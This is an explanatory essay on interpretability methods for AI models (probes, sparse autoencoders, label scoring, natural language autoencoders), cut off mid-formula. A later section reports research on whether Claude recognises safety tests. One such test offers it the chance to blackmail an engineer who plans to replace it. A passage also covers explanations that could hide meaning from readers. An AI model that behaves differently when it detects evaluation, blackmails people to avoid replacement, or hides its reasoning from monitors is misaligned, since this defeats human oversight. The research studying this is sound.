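# What makes a model's internal feature count as representing a concept

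## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what happens inside an AI system. Most AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a text, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that govern those steps are set by training, not written by engineers, so someone who can inspect every number in a network may still have no idea how it works.

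Researchers often pick out part of a network's activity and say what it represents. For example, they might say that one neuron represents dogs, or that one pattern of activity represents the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls this work representational interpretability and compares the internal patterns to the symbol "2", which represents the number two.

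In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported finding internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). According to Anthropic, they listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters feel each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and extracted a characteristic pattern for each word.

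The claim that a certain pattern in a model represents desperation has four parts. The first is the vehicle, the thing inside the system that does the representing. Here it is a direction, which is roughly one particular mix of the model's internal numbers. The second is the content, or what the vehicle represents. Here that is desperation, as opposed to the word "desperate" or the situation of someone who has run out of options. The third is the system, which here is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the claim may not hold for other models. The fourth is the task, such as continuing a story or answering a user. People tend to leave the task out, though a pattern that matters when the model writes fiction may do nothing when it writes code.

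### The basic terms, on a toy network

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces while processing an input. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the toy layer in this example produces only three. Suppose its activation is (1.2, 1.6, 3.0) for a passage in which a character begs for one more day to pay a debt, and (0.4, −0.3, 3.0) for a letter about a garden.

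A direction is a line through the space of possible activations. One example is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. This gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 3.0 = 2.0 for the debt passage and 0.24 − 0.24 + 0 = 0 for the garden letter.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. On the toy layer, it might be the rule "desperate if the projection exceeds 1". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, without a property chosen in advance, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The debt passage might become 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3.0 × (0, 0, 1), with zero for every other dictionary element. Chalmers describes a real case in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied an SAE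 with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and only around 100 units were active at a time. Claude itself did the interpreting, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how the model's behavior changes. Deleting the toy direction from the debt passage's activation leaves (0, 0, 3.0). Steering means adding a multiple of the direction. Adding two units turns the debt passage's activation into (2.4, 3.2, 3.0), whose projection onto the direction is 4.0. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation.

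The word "feature" causes more trouble than any of these because researchers use it for both vehicles and contents. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues. In one, "features are connected by weights", so the features must be parts of the network, which are vehicles. In another, a network has neurons for "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs, which are contents.

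*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains why confusing content with vehicles matters for research. Questions about content concern what a language model represents, such as causal facts about things or only which words tend to go together. Questions about vehicles concern which parts of the network do the representing, such as single neurons or directions across many neurons. Answering one kind of question may leave the other unanswered. It is safer to use "feature" only for the part of the network, without implying either way whether that part represents anything. "Representation" needs similar care, since machine-learning papers often use it for any intermediate activation.

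### Harding's three criteria

Many philosophers of cognitive science accept certain conditions for something to count as a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) puts these conditions in a form that people who work on language models can test.

Her set-up is a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She divides the network at some layer. The part before the cut turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the part after it turns $h(s)$ into an output. The vehicle is the whole pattern $h(D)$, meaning the activations for all the inputs in the task. A single activation, such as the 2.0 for the debt passage, is informative only to someone who knows the activations for other inputs. The content is some property $Z$ of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun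 or a verb.

Her first criterion is information: the pattern of activations bears information about $Z$. In plain words, learning the activation should make you less unsure whether the input has the property. Information in this sense is everywhere. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the stock examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. The usual measure is mutual information,

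$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once you know the activation. If half the passages in a collection are about desperate people, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Should every one of those passages project to about 2 on the toy direction and every other passage to about 0, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full bit. Now ask whether the passage has an even number of words. If the projections are spread the same way for even and odd, that direction carries 0 bits about the matter and fails the criterion.

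The next criterion is use, which means that the system uses the information to perform the task. Harding gives an example credited to a referee, in which a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". A researcher then deletes the information about singular and plural from an activation. If the model now splits evenly between "is" and "are", that is evidence that it was using the information. If it instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still prefers the singular as strongly as before, so the result is no evidence that the activation encoded number. To pass the test, the deletion must cause the damage you would expect from losing the supposed content, not just any damage.

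The last criterion, misrepresentation, requires that an activation could, at least in principle, get $Z$ wrong. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation would be that an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb, when in this sentence it is a noun. To test this, researchers could change the activation to mark a noun and leave everything else the same. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable. A layer with no information about parts of speech does not represent them, so it could not make this mistake. Smoke also fails this criterion, because smoke from a theatre's smoke machine does not misrepresent the presence of fire.

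Harding wants this criterion because researchers use representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. The 2025 paper also objects to tying representation to a task, at least in a general theory, but grants that this does no harm in Harding's applied project.

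Harding offers the criteria as "building blocks in a theory of representation", not as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she lets practitioners treat them as a rough definition. In practice, the evidence that a feature meets each criterion comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

Philosophers' own theories of content also rely mainly on information and use. As Chalmers describes them, information concerns a state's causes and use concerns its effects. Neither seems sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for concepts like addition or democracy, which have no typical look or sound. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has.

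### Information, usability and use

Many researchers who write "represents" do not mean to claim everything on Harding's list. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the ways these fields use the word into three levels.

At Level 1, representation as information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not a coincidence. By this standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are.

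At Level 2, representation as usable, the information should matter to something the system is trying to do, be in a format that the rest of the system could plausibly read, or both. Information can meet one condition without the other. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, which is useful, but that information is too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. In a rat running a maze, a simple decoder may be able to read the texture of the walls from neural activity, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find its way through. The typical evidence at this level is a linear probe, because linear readability is a common stand-in for what later parts of a network could pick up.

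Level 3, representation as used, requires the state to have a causal effect on what the system does. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about motion. Researchers say that one area, MT, represents the direction partly because interventions there change the monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues give good reasons not to rank these notions and treat only the highest as real representation. Each notion suits a different kind of work. An engineer comparing ways to compress data can study any function of the data as a representation, without first settling whether anything uses it. Someone who wants to reuse a trained network for a new task needs to know what information it holds in readable form, whether or not the old task drew on it. Requiring actual use would also exclude information that is of little use now but will matter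 later, such as a foreign phrase that someone memorises by sound before learning the language.

A state can also meet one level without meeting the one before it. A mouse's place cells normally track its location, but they can also fire in the order of a route the mouse has never taken. This activity may be useful for planning while carrying no information about the present state of the world. Researchers can also show that a state is used without knowing what it represents. A region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but decades of work have not settled whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

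The choice of level also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a brain area involved in recognising faces reacts to an electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face. If we consider only the information its activity carries, the activity correctly represents "face or face-like thing". The response to the outlet is a misrepresentation only if we assume that the area's job is to find faces.

The same result can therefore support "represents" in one sense but not in another. Suppose a linear probe detects desperation from a model layer's activations with high accuracy. This establishes the information claim, and also the usability claim if desperation matters to the task. It doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

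*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that information about emotion can be read from a story's words without any model of the story. The study gave each word one fixed list of numbers, the same in every context, and averaged the lists over the words of a story. The averages identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. So decoding of this kind cannot show, by itself, that a language model represents emotion concepts in any stronger sense than a word list does. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering along their directions changes what Claude does, which is evidence about whether Claude uses the information.

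At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster what level they think about representations at and what level they publish at. Some thought in terms of causal use but published on usability, and others thought about usability but published on information. No one published at a higher level than they thought at. The poll was informal, but it suggests that readers have reason to check whether a paper's experiments tested the sense of "represents" used in its discussion.

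### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even if a direction passed every test above, that would not show that the model believes anything, though the word "represents" may suggest it does. Desperation is a concept, and a concept by itself is neither true nor false. *This user is desperate* is a proposition, which applies the concept to a particular person and is true or false. To believe that the user is desperate, a system must also have a certain attitude towards that proposition.

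Chalmers uses the concepts *kill* and *humans* to illustrate the difference between representing concepts and representing a proposition. Both concepts may be active in a system that represents *Kill humans* and in one that represents *Don't kill humans*, so you could not tell the two systems apart from a list of active concepts. The desperation direction has the same limitation. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion concept is relevant to the current context and do not maintain a lasting emotional state. A high projection could therefore come from a desperate user, a desperate character in a story the user wants edited, or perhaps a sentence denying that anyone is desperate.

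A model can have different attitudes to the same proposition. It might treat *this user is desperate* as true, give it a probability of 0.3, or suppose it for the sake of a hypothetical question. It might also have it as a goal, and act to make the user desperate. Which attitude the model has matters a great deal for safety. Attributing attitudes to a model need not presuppose that it has a mind. Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations, and standing ones would be in the weights, the numbers fixed by training.

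The usual methods are much better at finding concepts than at finding propositions, goals or probabilities. An SAE can have a dictionary element for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it cannot have one for every proposition about the bridge, because the number of such propositions is unlimited. Probes can target a proposition when the researcher knows whether it is true, such as the proposition that there is a black tile on square e4 in a board game. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers discusses, trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. They combined these to recover propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals and probabilities.

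Some features may not represent a concept at all. One feature in the Claude 3 Sonnet study is active when the model flatters its user, and the researchers labelled it "sycophancy". But a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can. The feature may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour without representing anything.

That example depends on the label, and labels raise a difficulty that better experiments may not remove. A researcher or another model writes the label after looking at examples, and the same examples usually fit more than one description. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz 2023) observes that where we see a plane, an image classifier may "see" a shiny tube with horizontal bars. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* raises the same doubt about Claude, whose emotion vectors may be picking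 up kinds of situation that go along with emotions. Harding accepts that one vehicle can have several contents, and that when two properties always occur together in training, it may be indeterminate which of them an activation represents. Philosophers of action have encountered a similar problem, since one movement of a finger can be both flipping a switch and lighting a room.

Anyone who says that a direction represents desperation needs to say which tests the claim has to pass, given the sense of "represents" it relies on. They also need to say whether one of the labels has to be wrong if someone else labels the same direction "has run out of options".

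## Finding a candidate feature and writing its label

Researchers first pick out a part of the network's activity as a candidate feature. Then a person or, often, another AI model writes a label for what it seems to represent. A mistake in either step carries over into all the later tests.

### Neurons, directions, dictionary elements and subspaces

The simplest candidate is a single neuron, whose output is one entry in an activation. But most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model encodes more features than it has dimensions (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*).

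Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must encode three properties, A, B and C. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), which projects to 1 on A's direction and −0.5 on the other two, so ignoring negative projections gives the right answer. But the first neuron's output is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so no single property accurately labels it. If all three properties are present at once, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only when most properties are absent most of the time.

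A direction is therefore usually a better candidate than a neuron. Researchers who already have a property in mind can find a direction by training a probe, or by comparing activations on texts with and without the property. An SAE can find directions without a property chosen in advance. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that each element of an SAE's dictionary is a pair of directions. The SAE uses one to read from the activation and determine how active the element is, and writes the other into its reconstruction when the element is active. The two can differ, so someone who says that an SAE element represents dogs should say which direction is the vehicle.

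The vehicle can also be a subspace, which is a plane or higher-dimensional equivalent containing every combination of a few directions. A subspace suits a property that takes more than one number to describe, such as a location on a map.

### The linear representation hypothesis and a stronger one

The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

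$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, each $a_i$ is a direction, and $z_i(x)$ is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly property $i$ is present. The number of properties $M$ can be much larger than the number of entries in the activation, but at most $K$ of them are present in any one text. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the nonzero terms might be tennis, the two players, England and a decisive victory.

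Peng and colleagues prove that if such a decomposition exists, and the texts are varied enough, there isn't much freedom to choose another. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least twice as many elements on some texts. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree standing alone. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that real networks have such a decomposition.

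There is good evidence that many properties have their own directions in real networks. A much stronger hypothesis is that a network consists entirely of such directions, and that people can understand each one by itself. If this were true, researchers could list all of a model's features, check each one for danger and know what the model was capable of. I think the hypothesis is unlikely, or at least hard to accept given the following arguments.

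There may be no fixed set of simple concepts for the directions to match. It isn't clear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler. A large dictionary can also list combinations as if they were basic. Three colours and three shapes need only six directions, but a larger SAE could learn nine elements, one for each coloured shape. With enough elements, it could learn one for each text in its training data, which would explain nothing.

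Some directions may also correspond to nothing in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who understands the program. A network could have similar directions, and nobody would work out their role from the texts that activate them.

The most serious objection is that a system can act on something without having any part that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because a long search favoured it, although no single part of the program represents why the move is good. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce without representing that goal anywhere. Similarly, a complete list of a model's directions might contain nothing labelled "deception" even though the model deceives people. This matters a great deal for guaranteeing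 that a model is safe, but much less for showing that one particular feature exists.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ holds the reading directions and $W_{dec}$ the writing directions. The vectors $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that removes negative values and keeps most of the list at zero. Training adjusts all of these except $\sigma$ to reduce

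$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes using too much of the dictionary. In the original version, this penalty is the sum of the entries of $z$. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries, so it needs no penalty.

Nothing in this formula refers to concepts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if nobody could understand the elements. Many elements do turn out to be readable, but that is a finding about trained networks rather than a consequence of the formula. The formula also gives a low loss to some dictionaries that mislead their readers.

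Suppose a layer has one direction for women's names and another, at right angles to it, for the name "Lily", and the word "Lily" adds 1 unit along each. An SAE with an element for each direction reconstructs this activation exactly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a "Lily" element that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it just as well using only that element, with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is lower. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "women's names" element is active for Anna and Maria but not for Lily.

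Researchers call this absorption. It is hard to notice from a label, because someone reading the texts where the element is most active will see only women's names. But anyone who uses the element to detect women's names will miss Lily. More training data doesn't reliably help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) often did better on a measure of absorption than one trained on 500 million.

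The elements an SAE learns can also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE may have one element for dogs, where a larger one has an element for each of several breeds and none for dogs in general. This is called feature splitting. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and found that about 70% of the elements in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 elements. This is evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that splitting is a sign that the elements are products of the chosen size, though the other 30% did not persist through all the sizes. In some cases a broad category became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again at the largest sizes, so splitting may sometimes be temporary.

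### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random values, and a number called the seed determines them. Changing the seed changes much of the dictionary the SAE learns, which suggests that the dictionary isn't simply there to be found. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 elements on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and changed only the seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their elements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that often fewer than half of the elements recur, and that the rare or context-specific ones vary most.

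Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has learned the same elements it would learn from more data. In one experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's, but just 2% of the SAE's elements had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

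Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, to see how often individual elements reappear. They counted two elements as a match if the cosine of the angle between their writing directions was at least 0.7. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of elements reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures don't contradict the 30% from Llama, because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

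The unstable elements mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them from the reconstruction did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Their labels were also more likely to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. But they were not just noise, because the subspace they covered in one SAE closely matched the one they covered in the others.

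For example, two SAEs can divide the same plane differently and still reconstruct the activation (1, 3) equally well. One might have the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1), and write the activation as 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1). Another might have (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and write it as 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6). Both reconstructions are exact, use two elements, and have a penalty of 4. Yet (1, 0) has no match in the second SAE, where its highest cosine with any element is 0.6.

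Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but an element for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce instability, though not that it causes all the instability in real models.

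Anyone making a claim about an SAE element should train several SAEs and report how often the element recurs. If the element doesn't recur but its subspace does, the subspace is the better candidate for the vehicle.

### How a model writes and scores a label

A large SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. They run many texts through the network and record how active each feature is on each token. For each feature, they show the language model the passages with the highest activity and ask what those passages have in common. The answer, perhaps "legal clauses", becomes the label.

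To score the label, researchers give it to a language model, called the simulator, along with new texts. The simulator predicts from the label alone how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In a simpler version, the simulator predicts only whether the feature will be active on a given text.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 and used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. Low scores are expected under superposition, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no good short label. But the score also depends on how well the simulator works. Feldhus and Kopf add that the labels change with the prompt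 and the model that writes them, and are often too broad.

A high score can be misleading as well. Suppose an SAE element has activity 2 when a passage mentions a deadline and 0 otherwise. In most of its top passages, somebody is running out of time to pay a debt or save a life, so the language model labels it "desperation". The researchers test the label on 20 new passages. Ten mention a deadline, and nine of those are about desperate people. Of the ten without a deadline, one is about a desperate person. The simulator predicts 2 for every desperate passage and 0 for the rest, so it is right about 18 of the 20. The correlation is

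$$\frac{9 \times 9 - 1 \times 1}{10 \times 10} = 0.8,$$

which would put the label among the best of those for GPT-2 XL. Yet it is wrong.

To find the error, the researchers need passages that have deadlines without desperation, and desperation without deadlines. They could use five desperate passages with a deadline, five desperate passages without one, five calm passages with a deadline, such as reminders about library books, and five calm passages without one. The simulator is now right half the time, and the correlation is (5 × 5 − 5 × 5)/100 = 0. The label "deadlines" would score 1 on both sets. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers recognised that the score can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it, and that a label that scores well may fail on different data.

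Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic labels for the SAEs' elements could still get high scores. This can happen because the activations of an untrained network still depend on the words in its input. The random network could still be identified because few of its elements recurred from seed to seed.

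### Labels for what a feature does

All these labels describe what makes a feature active. A label can also describe how the feature affects the model's output. For example, a feature might be active after an opening bracket and make a closing bracket more likely. It could be labelled "inside brackets", based on the input, or "a closing bracket is due", based on its effect on the output. To check the second label, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see whether the probability of a closing bracket rises or falls with it.

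Liu and Deng label an element's input and output sides without example texts. For the input side, they compare the element's reading direction with the model's input token vectors, which shows which tokens tend to activate it. For the output side, they compare its writing direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows which tokens it makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the elements with a clear meaning on the input side were mostly in the early layers, and those with a clear meaning on the output side were mostly in the later ones.

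They checked the output labels by deleting elements. For each of 100 clearly labelled elements per layer, they measured how much deleting it changed the score of the token it was most closely tied to, and compared this with the effect of deleting an element of similar size without a clear label. The labelled element had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This deletion test is better evidence about what an element does than a list of passages that activate it.

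A list of tokens can leave an element's meaning unclear. One element in Gemma-2-9B is tied to "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so its list shows the topic but not whether the element has anything to do with trusting someone. Only about a quarter of the elements in the two Gemma models met the researchers' standard for a clear output label. Others may affect which earlier words the next layer draws on, which a list of tokens would not show.

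### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for describing a whole activation in English without using a dictionary of features (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

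Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is now the text that the verbaliser writes about the activation $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor makes from it. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

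When training started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be attending to in each passage, and first trained both copies on its summaries. During the main training, an added penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting far from that style. The loss doesn't require explanations to be readable, so they are readable largely because of how training began.

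The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$FVE = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average leads to an error of 0.5, for example, an FVE of 0.7 means that the error has fallen to 0.15. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

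An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For example, an explanation of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training,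 even as the reconstructions improved.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model is representing its situation as a test. It is trained on questions with known answers instead of on reconstruction, which makes it more direct, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction, and the oracles' answers also included made-up claims stated with confidence.

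### Does Claude know when it is being tested?

The best-known use of natural language autoencoders is to study evaluation awareness. Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

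To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested in its visible output.

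Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers looked for indirect support for their measure of this awareness in three ways. The measure was higher in tests than in ordinary use. On all six evaluations they tried, it rose when they steered Claude towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered Claude away from it. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

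These results can be used to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often Claude believes it is in a test. Counting a response as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test makes the result very sensitive to rare errors. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would be counted as aware by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and say that the measure isn't calibrated. The measure can also miss awareness, since it found less on the blackmail test than Claude's written reasoning showed.

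### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to treating a successful reconstruction as evidence that an explanation is true. Rebuilding an activation requires enough information to identify it, but not an account of what it does. They imagine an explanation that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then gives the state's supposed purpose, breaking bad news gently. The word list may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the stated purpose could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

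Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version of the point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "calm" where it would have written "desperate", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back. The reconstructions don't change, so neither does the FVE. But anyone who reads the explanations will think that desperate passages are calm, and even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out.

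Some evidence suggests that existing autoencoders don't rely much on private codes like this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's own experiments, the main problem was that the explanations lacked the detail needed to tell a true account from a similar false one, and private conventions didn't account for this.

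Those experiments used autoencoders for two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of false ones that differed in one or two claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the explanations, and 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Yet methods based on the explanations or the activations did much better at identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with 58–74% for Qwen. We would expect this gap from Šekrst and Geld's argument, although it may be smaller for larger models.

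Denamganaï also looked for information about the model's processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the hint never appeared in the explanations. So if a property is missing from an explanation, that is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

The Anthropic researchers recommend using explanations to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means, as they did with the Russian responses. They don't claim that reconstruction proves an explanation true, and they warn that the verbaliser, being a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. One experiment used Claude's behaviour as evidence instead of the reconstruction score. Claude had been choosing even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised"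 in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the outputs. Claude then chose odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks have some value, but argue that they are weakest where people most want to rely on the method. In the evaluation study, the checks show that some state of Claude differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is formatted like a benchmark" could give the same results as a belief about being tested. The steering experiment narrows the possibilities a little, because the researchers built their direction from a prompt that told Claude it was being tested. But the direction might still represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is under way. As with deadlines and desperation, it would help to have cases where these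 explanations predict different results, such as artificial-looking exercises from real users and tests that look like ordinary work.

They propose reporting each explanation in two fields. The first would be for what identifies the activation, which a good reconstruction can support. The second would be for what the activation does, which would count as a hypothesis until it had passed a test on the model's behaviour. For Claude, "differs between tests and ordinary use" would go in the first field, and "believes that it is being tested" in the second.

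## Testing whether the information is there

Once a candidate feature has a label, researchers can check whether the model's activity depends on the labelled property, usually by training a probe. Probes are easy to train and often score well, so most of the effort goes into working out what a good score means.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe for desperation, a researcher labels a set of passages as desperate or not, runs them through the model and records one layer's activation for each. Researchers often use the activation for the last token, because in most language models only the last token can draw on the whole passage. The probe never receives the text. A linear probe computes

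$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

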